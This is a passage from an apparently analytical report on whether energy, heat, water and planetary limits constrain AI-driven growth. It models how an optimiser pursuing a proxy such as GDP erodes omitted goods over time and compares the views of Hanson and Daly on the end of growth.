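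Water limits depend even more on location. Many data centres cool their chips by evaporating water, which then leaves the local supply, though the amounts vary widely. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* cites a source reporting that Microsoft's data centres in Wisconsin will use up to 8.4 million gallons a year, about as much as 80 American households. That is little compared with Lake Michigan, but it could matter in a dry valley with one overused aquifer. Operators can save water by cooling with air. This usually takes more electricity, but growth can relax the limit on electricity, while it can barely relax the limit on local water.

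Phones, computers and AI servers all need memory chips, and a few manufacturers make most of them. When AI companies pay more, manufacturers have a reason to move production from phone memory to server memory, and phones then become more expensive or come with less memory. No physical limit prevents manufacturers from building more factories, so the supply of phone memory should eventually recover. But a chip factory takes years to build, and manufacturers may hesitate if they fear that AI demand will collapse before it opens.

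### When waste heat would rival greenhouse warming

The limit on greenhouse gases in a habitable climate is much harder to raise than the capacity of a power grid, and emissions are already bringing us closer to it. The Earth's energy imbalance is the difference between the energy it absorbs from the Sun and the energy it radiates into space. In a stable climate it would average about zero. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026) estimated it at 1.12 watts per square metre for 2013 to 2025 in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*. About 90% of the extra heat goes into the ocean.

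Human energy use of 20 terawatts, spread over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres, comes to 0.039 watts per square metre. It would have to grow about 29-fold, to roughly 570 terawatts, to match the present imbalance. The time this takes is ln 29 divided by the growth rate:

| Growth in energy use | Years until waste heat matches the present imbalance |
|---|---|
| 1.3% a year (the rate in 2025) | 260 |
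| 2.3% a year | 146 |
| 3% a year | 112 |
| 15% a year | 22 |

Rounding the imbalance down to 1 watt per square metre would lower the factor to about 25 and the last two times to 107 and 21 years. In an economy that doubled every 14 months, waste heat would reach this level in less than six years.

Waste heat would reach this threshold long before it made the planet uninhabitable. At the threshold, it would initially warm the Earth as fast as the present energy imbalance does. In *Thermal emissions and climate change*, Cowern and Ahn (2008) associate nearly 3 watts per square metre of extra heating with eventual warming of 3 to 4 degrees. By that ratio, 1.12 watts would eventually add 1.1 to 1.5 degrees. Balbi and Lingam's simpler formula gives only about 0.3 degrees because it omits the extra warming caused by melting ice and added water vapour. The higher range is more realistic, and it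 includes the 1.37 degrees of warming that people had caused by 2025.

Waste heat is also very unevenly spread. Balbi and Lingam checked their formula against a climate simulation with an assumed rise in waste heat to about 1.2 watts per square metre over the continental United States and western Europe by 2100. Industrial regions could therefore reach the threshold while the global average is still well below it.

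Earlier forecasts of this kind put the limits far too early. *Population Growth, Energy Use* recounts that the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner proposed in 1975 limiting the Earth's warming from waste heat to about 1 degree, which he thought would take 2,100 terawatts. Energy use in Western economies was then growing by 7% a year, and at that rate the world would have reached his limit around 2050. Growth has since averaged about 2% a year, which would put the date after 2250.

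### Why solar power adds less heat

Solar panels warm the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. That is usually between 10% and 40% of the sunlight, because ordinary ground already absorbs the rest. Cowern and Ahn write the gain as

extra heat = (a − p) × sunlight × area

where a is the fraction of light that the ground reflected and p is the fraction that the panel reflects. Dividing by the electricity produced gives (a − p) / e, where e is the panel's efficiency.

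| Source of electricity | Extra heat per joule of electricity |
|---|---|
| Nuclear or fossil plant, 35–50% efficient | 2.0 to 2.9 joules |
| Black panels, 20% efficient, on ground that reflects 30% | 1.5 joules |
| Black panels, 50% efficient, on the same ground | 0.6 joules |
| Black panels, 20% efficient, on ground that reflects 10% | 0.5 joules |
| Wind, wave and tidal power | Almost none |

Solar power has a clear advantage over fuel, but today's panels lose much of that advantage in a bright desert. Cowern and Ahn suggest backing panels with a layer that reflects the infrared light they can't convert to electricity. In their idealised model, some of these panels would reflect more light than the desert did and so cool the planet slightly. They also consider power stations that run on the temperature difference between warm surface water and the deep ocean. At 6% efficiency, these would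 remove about 16 joules of heat from the surface for each joule of electricity, though the heat moved to the deep ocean would slowly return.

The choice of energy source could matter even if growth is slow. Cowern and Ahn project energy use growing by 1% a year in a world that has phased out coal and runs mainly on nuclear power or on fossil fuels with carbon capture. Heating from carbon dioxide would decline after mid-century, but waste heat would offset the decline for about a hundred years and eventually push total heating higher. The assumption about coal now looks optimistic, as Forster and colleagues report that greenhouse gas emissions over the past decade were the highest on record. For now, greenhouse gases warm the climate far more than waste heat does. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) estimates that eliminating all human waste heat would remove only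 a thirty-sixth of Earth's energy imbalance.

### Whether heat will constrain AI first

In *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, heat will be AI's main bottleneck "in the coming decades", ahead of data and capital. They give no figure for the heat limit and no date for reaching it, but the threshold above allows a rough test.

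Data centres' energy use is growing by 15% a year. If all energy use grew that fast, waste heat would match Earth's present energy imbalance in 22 years. But data centres use only about 0.05 terawatts and would need about 62 years to produce that much heat on their own. If all their electricity came from nuclear or fossil-fuel power stations, heat from those stations would bring the date forward by five to seven years. Waits for grid connections are already delaying data centres. Heat would become the main constraint within a few decades only if AI made the whole economy's energy use grow much faster, as an industrial explosion would.

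Zhu and Zhu also suggest, reasonably, that the danger may be closer than such sums imply, because complex ecosystems can collapse suddenly after absorbing stress for a long time. But the present imbalance is adding 29 times as much heat as human energy use releases, so greenhouse gases would probably trigger such a collapse before heat from energy use did. Their statement that the Earth's heat outlet is "already performing near maximum capacity" is mistaken, since a planet radiates more as it warms, although there is a limit to how much warming living things can stand.

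Zhu and Zhu expect AI to save energy at first. More than 40,000 large ships are at sea at any time, and planning better routes for them would use far less energy than it saved in fuel. Later, AI systems might expand production until their own energy use exceeded the savings. This would be an example of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency increases total use. Zhu and Zhu compare four paths: growing without AI until the Earth overheats, using AI's energy savings for more computing, keeping much of the savings to cool the planet, and growing right up to the heat limit. They favour the path that uses the savings for more computing while keeping total heat near its present level.

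Under that rule, AI could expand only by using energy that people had saved elsewhere. Society would have chosen a fixed energy budget about a century before waste heat became a serious problem at 3% growth. The rule would also limit wind power and coal alike, despite their very different effects on the climate. A limit on greenhouse gases would address the more urgent danger at a lower cost.

### Planetary boundaries

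Heat is one of many pressures on the planet. In 2009, scientists proposed "planetary boundaries", safe limits for nine processes that keep the Earth habitable for people. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) finds that people have crossed seven of these boundaries. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, reports that four of the seven are in the high-risk zone: climate change, damage to the biosphere, the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and synthetic pollutants. The other three (land use, fresh water and ocean acidification) are in a zone of increasing risk. Ozone and airborne particles remain within their boundaries.

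In 2012 the Breakthrough Institute's *Planetary Boundaries* objected that six of the nine processes have no global threshold at which their behaviour changes, so any number set for them is arbitrary. Using less nitrogen fertiliser in Africa, where many farms need more, would do nothing for a polluted coast elsewhere. The institute also points out that human welfare rose for decades while most of the benefits people get from ecosystems declined. It prefers to speak of trade-offs, which people have to settle politically. The ecologist Montoya and co-authors (2018) argue that the framework has no evidence behind it on biodiversity and is too vague for those who manage biodiversity.

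The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A fundamental misrepresentation of the planetary boundaries framework* (2017) defends the framework by arguing that such critics confuse boundaries with tipping points. A boundary marks where risk starts to rise, and people can set one without knowing exactly where a collapse would begin, or whether there would be one. This answers the charge that every boundary needs a threshold, but not the objection about place, because a full river in Norway does not refill a dry one in Spain.

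The critics' point about place makes limits more pressing for fixed-budget trade-offs, since each river basin or forest can run out separately. But none of these boundaries stops growth by itself. The world economy has kept growing after people crossed seven of them, and a boundary limits a company only if someone enforces it.

### An economy that pursues growth

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) trace these pressures to an economy that pursues growth as a goal. They argue that AI systems developed in such an economy will learn to pursue growth too, so aligning AI with human values requires changing the economy's goals first. They warn that "the opportunity cost of this growth could be humanity itself." In this report's terms, GDP is a proxy objective, and a more capable optimiser would sacrifice more of whatever GDP omits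 in order to raise it.

Their main remedy is satisficing, which means meeting several minimum standards at once without pushing any one goal to an extreme. They take the standards from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a ring-shaped diagram. Its inner edge marks what everyone needs, such as health and education, and its outer edge marks the planetary boundaries. The goal is to meet everyone's needs without crossing those boundaries.

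In Neth's two-good example, a satisficing system told to provide at least 3 units each of happiness and beauty would need 16 of the 20 units of resources and could then stop. It would have no reason to destroy beauty for a little more happiness. If people asked for 3.5 units of each, the system would need 22.6 units of resources and could not meet both standards. Satisficing also protects only the standards people specify. Someone still has to notice when one is missing, although a system that stops when it has done enough will do less damage to whatever people forgot.

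O'Neill and colleagues doubt that efficiency alone will reduce resource use, because people tend to produce more when production becomes cheaper. They therefore propose caps on resources, such as limits on data centres' energy use or "compute budgets", and taxes that make polluters pay for the harm they do. A cap protects things that further resource use would harm, such as a river or the climate, but it also fixes the budget earlier than physical limits would. If a government capped resources at 16 units in Neth's example when both goods stood at 3, an optimiser that counted only happiness would have no spare resources to use first, so it would start cutting beauty at once. Caps therefore work much better alongside a change of goals than in place of one.

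O'Neill and colleagues argue mostly by analogy and do not test whether an AI system developed in a different economy would be safer. A cooperative or a state laboratory could also train a system on a bad proxy. Their case for caps is stronger because it requires only that resource use does harm and that efficiency has not kept that use down.

### Data centres in orbit

Some companies hope to avoid the Earth's limits by moving computing into space. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) describes SpaceX's application to the US communications regulator for one million solar-powered satellites, which would add 100 gigawatts of AI computing a year. Blue Origin has applied for 51,600, and Google may launch the first satellites of its Project Suncatcher as early as 2027. Satellites in the right orbit have sunlight almost all the time. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via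 Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) notes that they also need no local power or water and avoid disputes over planning permission.

Keeping them cool is difficult because space has no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, assumes an ideal radiator at 370 kelvins (97°C), which would need about 950 square metres of surface per megawatt. Turyshev allows for imperfect surfaces and other losses, and arrives at 2,500 square metres. At that rate, 100 gigawatts of computing would need 250 square kilometres of radiators.

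Estimates of the cost differ mainly because they assume different weights and launch prices. Van Berkel uses Elon Musk's figure of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and an expected future price of $200 per kilogram. Launching a gigawatt would then cost $2 billion, compared with $35 to $60 billion for a data centre of that size on the ground. Turyshev calculates that the whole spacecraft, including panels, batteries and radiators, would weigh about 40 kilograms per kilowatt. Launching a gigawatt would then cost $8 billion at $200 per kilogram, or about $136 billion at today's price of roughly $3,400. Turyshev concludes that building and launching the satellites would together have to cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to compete with data centres on Earth.

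Even cheap launches would not make orbit suitable for every kind of computing. Van Berkel finds that answering users' questions could work well there, because a single satellite could handle each question. But training a leading model requires thousands of machines to exchange data constantly, and laser links between satellites carry about a thousandth as much data as the cables in a data centre. Training in orbit might therefore cost more than 100 times as much. This estimate is crude, and the faster links that Google envisages would narrow the gap, but van Berkel thinks even ten years is optimistic for competitive training in space. SpaceX told investors that its timeline "may be difficult or impossible to determine."

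Orbital data centres could still reduce waste heat on Earth, since they send down only data. Zhu and Zhu add that each must save more heat than its launch releases, which a rough calculation suggests is achievable. A large rocket burning 1,000 tonnes of methane releases about 5 × 10¹³ joules. If it carries 200 tonnes of satellites at Turyshev's weight per unit of power, the satellites would supply 5 megawatts and take about four months to use that much energy.

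Van Berkel notes that Musk's cost comparison leaves out the satellites' effects on the ozone layer and astronomy. The satellites last about five years and then burn up in the atmosphere, leaving particles of aluminium oxide. Van Berkel cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes of satellites a year changed temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere by 1.5 degrees and altered the springtime ozone hole. Musk's plans involve at least a hundred times as much, which could threaten one of the two planetary boundaries that people have not crossed. Radio noise and infrared light from the satellites would also make some astronomical observations impossible.

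The plans are also small compared with the world's energy use. If SpaceX launched 100 gigawatts every year and each satellite lasted five years, the total in orbit would level off at 500 gigawatts, or 2.5% of present use. Homes, farms and factories would still need nearly all their energy on the ground.

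## Whether losses begin at the ceiling, before it or not at all

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for a budget of any size, every attribute omitted from the objective is at its minimum once optimisation finishes. Growth alone therefore does not protect these attributes, but it can delay their loss. It can also make the final state better if the increase in goods the objective counts makes up for what people lose.

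### A budget a thousand times larger

In Neth's two-good example, the feasible states are those where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. Suppose that growth raises the limit a thousandfold:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20,000

The proxy is still highest when y is zero. Setting y to zero uses one unit of the budget and leaves 19,999 for x, which reaches about 14.3. Making the budget a thousand times larger adds only about ten units of x, because each further unit uses twice as much of the budget as the last. The table compares welfare measured as the sum of the goods with welfare measured as their product.

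| State | x | y | Welfare as x + y | Welfare as x times y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.0 | 9 |
| Proxy maximised, budget of 20 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Proxy maximised, budget of 20,000 | 14.29 | 0.00 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Best state, budget of 20,000 | 13.29 | 13.29 | 26.6 | 177 |

If welfare is x + y, growth more than makes up for the loss of y once the budget passes 65 units, which would take about 50 years at 2.3% a year. People are then better off than at (3, 3). But the gap between the proxy's outcome and the best available state also grows, from 2.4 to 12.3, so correcting the goal becomes more valuable as the world gets richer.

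Neth's condition of Actual Balance holds when losing an omitted attribute leaves people worse off than today. If welfare is x times y, the proxy's outcome is worth zero at every budget, so the condition holds however large the economy becomes. If welfare is x + y, the condition stops holding at a budget of 65 units.

### Goods that can and cannot replace each other

Economists call goods substitutes when more of one makes up for less of another, and complements when each is worth little without the other. Adding x and y treats them as substitutes, while multiplying them makes each worthless without the other. Growth can compensate people for losing an omitted good only if the goods the proxy counts can replace it.

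Neth gives the example of a university department that judges its research by the number of papers it publishes. The department can let the significance of each paper fall slightly and still gain overall by publishing more. But if the papers have no significance, no number of them makes up for it, so doubling the department's staff would only produce more worthless papers.

Some goods are easy to replace only while they are plentiful. Resilience's *What is the limiting factor?* (2012) asks whether boats or fish limit the world's yearly catch. When the seas were full, more boats brought in more food, and losing some fish hardly mattered. Now the number of remaining fish limits the catch, and a larger fleet adds little. So although growth has compensated people for past losses, this is weak evidence that it would compensate them for much larger ones.

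Statisticians face the same choice when they combine many measures of progress into one. In the United Nations' *Counting What Counts* (2026), an expert group on alternatives to GDP warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which more machinery and education raise a country's total wealth while its natural environment deteriorates. Simply adding these up in one index implies that factories can replace forests. The group proposes separate limits for the environment partly for this reason. It could not agree on a single headline index and notes that there is no accepted method for weighting the parts.

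### A growing budget and a shrinking share

The theorem gives no dates for the losses, though Neth thinks it foolish to count on dying before they arrive. Dating them requires an assumption about speed. The illustrative model below makes the simplest one, and its rates are not measurements.

Suppose that an economy's budget grows by g a year, while an omitted good's share of the budget shrinks by d a year. The amount of the good is its share times the budget, so it changes by

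g − d

a year. If a town's revenue grows by 3% a year and the parks' share of it falls by 2% a year, the parks still get about 1% more money each year. Nobody sees any cuts, because there are none. If revenue growth drops to 1%, the parks start losing about 1% a year, even though the council treats them no worse than before.

Growth usually slows before it stops. A common way to represent this is logistic growth, in which the growth rate falls in a straight line from g₀ to zero as the budget B approaches a ceiling K:

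g = g₀ × (1 − B/K)

The good peaks when g equals d, which happens when

B/K = 1 − d/g₀

If growth starts at 3% and d is 2%, the omitted good starts to decline when the economy reaches 1 − 2/3, or one third, of its ceiling. It keeps declining while the economy triples in size.

Very fast growth can move the peak close to the ceiling. If growth starts at 70% a year, near the rates Binder calculates for a fully automated economy, and d stays at 2%, the good peaks at 97% of the ceiling. But AI might also speed up optimisation. If d rises in the same proportion as growth, to about 47% a year, the peak returns to one third of the ceiling and comes much sooner.

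To put dates on these cases, we can assume a ceiling of 340 times the present budget, which would be the limit if it were set by solar panels covering all the world's land.

| Growth at the start | Yearly fall in the good's share | Budget when the good peaks | Years until the peak | Amount at the peak (today = 1) | Years until it falls back to today's amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 33% of the ceiling | 171 | 3.7 | 289 |
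| 70% | 2% | 97% of the ceiling | 13 | 250 | 291 |
| 70% | 47% | 33% of the ceiling | 7 | 3.7 | 12 |

In the first two cases, the good falls back to today's amount at almost the same date. Faster growth gives people far more of it in the meantime but does not raise the ceiling. After 290 years, the share has fallen to about 1/340 of its starting value in both. In the third case, everything in the first happens about 23 times as fast, so people would have twelve years instead of nearly three centuries to notice the problem and respond.

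The timing depends on how growth ends. If the budget grew by 3% a year until it reached the ceiling and then stopped abruptly, the good would peak at that point, after 194 years. If, from the start, the good's share shrank faster than the budget grew (d > g), the good would decline at once. Energy use grew by 1.3% in 2025, so a good that depended on energy and lost 2% of its share each year would already be shrinking by 0.7% a year.

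The assumption that d stays constant after growth ends also matters a great deal. A share can fall just because all new resources go elsewhere. If a town keeps its parks budget at two million euros while its revenue grows by 3% a year, the parks' share falls by about 3% a year without any cuts. When revenue stops growing, the share stops falling and the parks still get two million euros. They lose money only if someone then starts to cut their budget. Someone trying to maximise road length would do this, but a council that only prefers to spend new money on roads might not.

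### Shares under expansion at the speed of light

An economy that expands into space at the speed of light can add to its resources for a very long time, but after t years its growth rate is at most 3/t. Setting this equal to d gives the year in which an omitted good starts to decline:

t = 3 / d

At d = 2%, the good starts to decline 150 years into the expansion. By year 300 it is at about 40% of its peak, and by year 1,000 it is at about a hundred-thousandth of it, although the civilisation is then almost 300 times larger than when the good peaked.

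At d = 0.1%, the formula gives 3,000 years, but the real figure would be closer to 2,000 because the growth rate within the Milky Way's thin disc slows to about 2/t. Exponential growth can make up for a steadily shrinking share as long as it is faster than the shrinkage, but expansion at the speed of light cannot do so indefinitely, however slowly the share shrinks. The decline would start even earlier for people who stay near their home star, because its light supply is fixed.

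### What would prevent the decline

The good's share might stop falling. Suppose it starts at 10% of the budget, falls by 2% a year and settles at 1% after about 115 years. In the first case in the table, the budget would still be growing faster than 2% a year then, so the amount of the good would never decline. It would end up at 34 times today's amount, with a tenth of its former share of a budget 340 times as large. An optimiser whose main goal shows diminishing returns would behave roughly like this.

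Some goods that the proxy omits still support it, such as the health of a factory's workers. These goods grow with the proxy for as long as they are linked to it, but Neth warns that hard optimisation can break such links.

Producing the counted goods can also cause harm. The economist Herman Daly (2018), in *Envisioning a successful steady-state economy*, uses the word "illth" for harm produced along with wealth, such as eroded topsoil, dry wells and plastic in the oceans. Farm runoff, for example, poisons a wetland more as farm output grows, even if the wetland loses no land or funding. The shrinking-share model leaves out this kind of damage, so it may underestimate environmental losses.

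A protected minimum would also prevent the decline if someone could enforce it, and growth reduces the sacrifice most minimums require. In the two-good example, keeping y at 3 means giving up 0.66 units of x when the budget is 20, but only 0.0005 units when it is 20,000. A much lower minimum can also be enough in a rich world. If welfare is x times y and the rule guarantees just one unit of y, welfare is 14.3 with the larger budget and 4.2 with the smaller one, compared with 9 at the start.

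Minimums that require land are an exception. A forest of a million hectares takes up the same share of the Earth's surface however rich people become, and the land may become more valuable for other uses as the economy grows. The cost of protecting a fixed share of land will therefore not necessarily fall.

People can also update the proxy as conditions change. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version of this remedy, the world must not change too much between reviews, so if the optimiser becomes 23 times as fast, people have to review its goal 23 times as often.

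Current statistics are too slow for that. According to the United Nations group, figures for several of the indicators it recommends arrive two to four years late on average. A good whose share falls by 2% a year loses 4% to 8% of that share before the figures appear. At 47% a year, it loses 61% to 85%.

### Hanson's return to subsistence

What happens to omitted goods after growth ends also depends on whether people, or their machines, can stop competing for resources. Robin Hanson's essay *This is the Dream Time* describes a distant future in which they can't. Hanson again argues from the number of atoms in the galaxy that economic growth must become extremely slow, and population can easily grow faster than that. People in rich countries now have fewer children, but some groups, such as the Hutterites, still have large families. Unless "strong central controls" prevent it, Hanson expects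 such groups to grow until most people have barely enough to live on.

This is the shrinking-share model applied to each person's income, with population growth as d. In a passage quoted on Econlib, Hanson puts median world income at about five times subsistence and says incomes must fall once the economy grows more slowly than the population could. If output stopped growing and the population rose by 1% a year, the typical income would reach subsistence in about 160 years. Hanson adds that this fall could happen sooner if people learned to create new people much faster, for example as computer emulations of human brains.

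Hanson thinks poverty would also change how people behave. Wealth protects people from the effects of their mistakes, so people today can live long and happy lives while holding false beliefs and following customs that don't help them or their children survive. They also spend more on leisure, medicine and charity in good times. Without that wealth, behaviour that helps people survive and reproduce would become dominant again. Competition would then act like an optimiser whose proxy is the number of descendants. Hanson expects wild nature to be mostly gone, though he thinks people would still be "basically happy".

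Hanson's argument depends on some groups continuing to have large families for a very long time. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* criticises the economist Thomas Malthus for assuming that population growth from an unusual period, when it had just sped up, would continue indefinitely. The post is about Malthus, but a similar caution applies to Hanson, because the children of today's large families may choose small ones. But Hanson's claim is harder to dismiss than Malthus's because it needs only one group to keep growing. If one person in 10,000 belonged to a group that grew by 2% a year while everyone else's numbers stayed constant, the group would outnumber everyone else after about 460 years.

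A reader of Hanson's essay objected to a different premise, that people will be free to have as many children as they like. The reader argued that those in charge would probably restrict reproduction wherever it caused them problems, so some regions might be crowded and poor while others stayed rich. Hanson's wording allows for this, so they disagree about how common such control would be.

In *dreamtime drift*, written about fifteen years later, Hanson admits he had not thought much about how hard and painful returning to adaptive behaviour might be. Even if people at the end of the process were content, the generations in between would see their incomes fall.

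### Daly's steady state

Daly sees the end of growth as something that societies should choose and plan for. Daly (1974), in *The Economics of the Steady State*, defines a steady-state economy as one with a constant population and a constant stock of physical wealth, each kept at "some chosen, desirable level". People maintain both with as little throughput as possible, where throughput is the flow of resources from extraction to waste. Daly describes progress in such an economy with an identity:

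service / throughput = (service / stock) × (stock / throughput)

Service is the satisfaction people get from what they have. A better-designed house gives more service from the same stock, and a house that lasts twice as long needs less throughput to maintain. Both improvements can continue after physical growth stops, although thermodynamics limits the second and Daly suspects that the human stomach and nervous system limit the first.

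Daly proposes three institutions to keep the economy steady. The government would auction quotas for extracting basic resources, people would trade licences to have children, and the law would set a minimum income and a maximum for both income and wealth. The quota auctions would help to pay for the minimum income. Daly considers the limits on inequality the most important of the three because growth has substituted for redistribution. Poor people can accept a small share of a growing economy in the hope of having more later, but that hope disappears once growth stops.

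The shrinking-share model supports this emphasis. In the table's first case, if a government used quotas to halve the ceiling and did nothing else, the omitted good would peak about 23 years earlier. Daly's proposals to provide a minimum income and to leave much of the natural world alone address the shrinking share itself.

Daly also wants the economy to stop well short of its limits. In his 2018 essay, he compares life near the limit to life on a submarine, where a small mistake can kill everyone and the captain therefore has absolute authority. Democracy, he argues, needs slack to absorb the errors that free people make. He does not claim to know the best size for an economy, and thinks learning to hold any size steady is more important. Without that ability, he wrote in 1974, people could only "wave goodbye to the optimum as we grow through it".

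Tradable birth licences are the hardest part of the plan to accept, since they would let the state decide who may have children. The 2018 essay instead recommends easy, voluntary access to contraceptives. This is much more humane, but it does not answer Hanson, whose argument is about people who want large families.

Hanson and Daly agree that growth must end and that free competition for what remains could leave most people poor. They differ mainly in what they expect institutions to achieve. On a single planet, governments can measure extraction and enforce quotas, so Daly's steady state is possible in principle, though it would need more international agreement than has ever existed. Hanson's prediction is more convincing for a civilisation spread over many stars. He expects coordination to be far harder then than today, and a group that refused to limit its numbers could settle where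 nobody was able to stop it.

### Measuring how fast shares shrink

Nobody has yet measured d in a way that settles when losses start, but existing statistics could provide a first estimate. Researchers could track the share of money, land, energy or time that goes to goods GDP leaves out. The United Nations group recommends 31 indicators, including healthy life expectancy, loneliness, air pollution and time spent on unpaid housework and care. Almost half of the 31 come from the Sustainable Development Goals.

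In one of the group's examples, median GDP per person in Eastern Africa rose from $509 to $846 over roughly a decade, while an index of how intact the region's biodiversity is fell from 73% to 68%. Relative to GDP, the index fell by between 5% and 6% a year. This is only a crude stand-in for d, because the index measures the condition of nature rather than the resources people leave to it. Hectares of land left wild would be a better measure.

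A falling share is not always a loss. As people get richer, they spend a smaller part of their income on food, yet most eat better. Researchers therefore need to measure how much of each good people have, as well as its share. UNSW BusinessThink's *Has global human wellbeing peaked?* describes evidence from more than 150 countries that human wellbeing worldwide may be peaking, especially once the effects of climate change are included. Such a peak would come while world energy use is still far below the solar ceiling. It would not show that a shrinking share was the cause, since wars, pandemics and ageing populations also affect wellbeing.

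The most useful evidence would come from places where growth has already stopped. If the omitted goods' shares fell during growth only because new money went elsewhere, they should stop falling in a stagnant economy. If they keep falling, someone is taking resources from those goods, and the model's assumption of a constant d becomes more plausible. The United Nations group counts only two years between 1980 and 2025 in which the world economy shrank, so global figures offer few tests, but towns, companies and countries offer many more.

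Researchers could also test whether AI raises d by comparing hospitals, schools or firms that hand decisions to AI systems with similar ones that don't. They could check whether work not covered by performance targets loses staff and money faster in the organizations that use AI this way.
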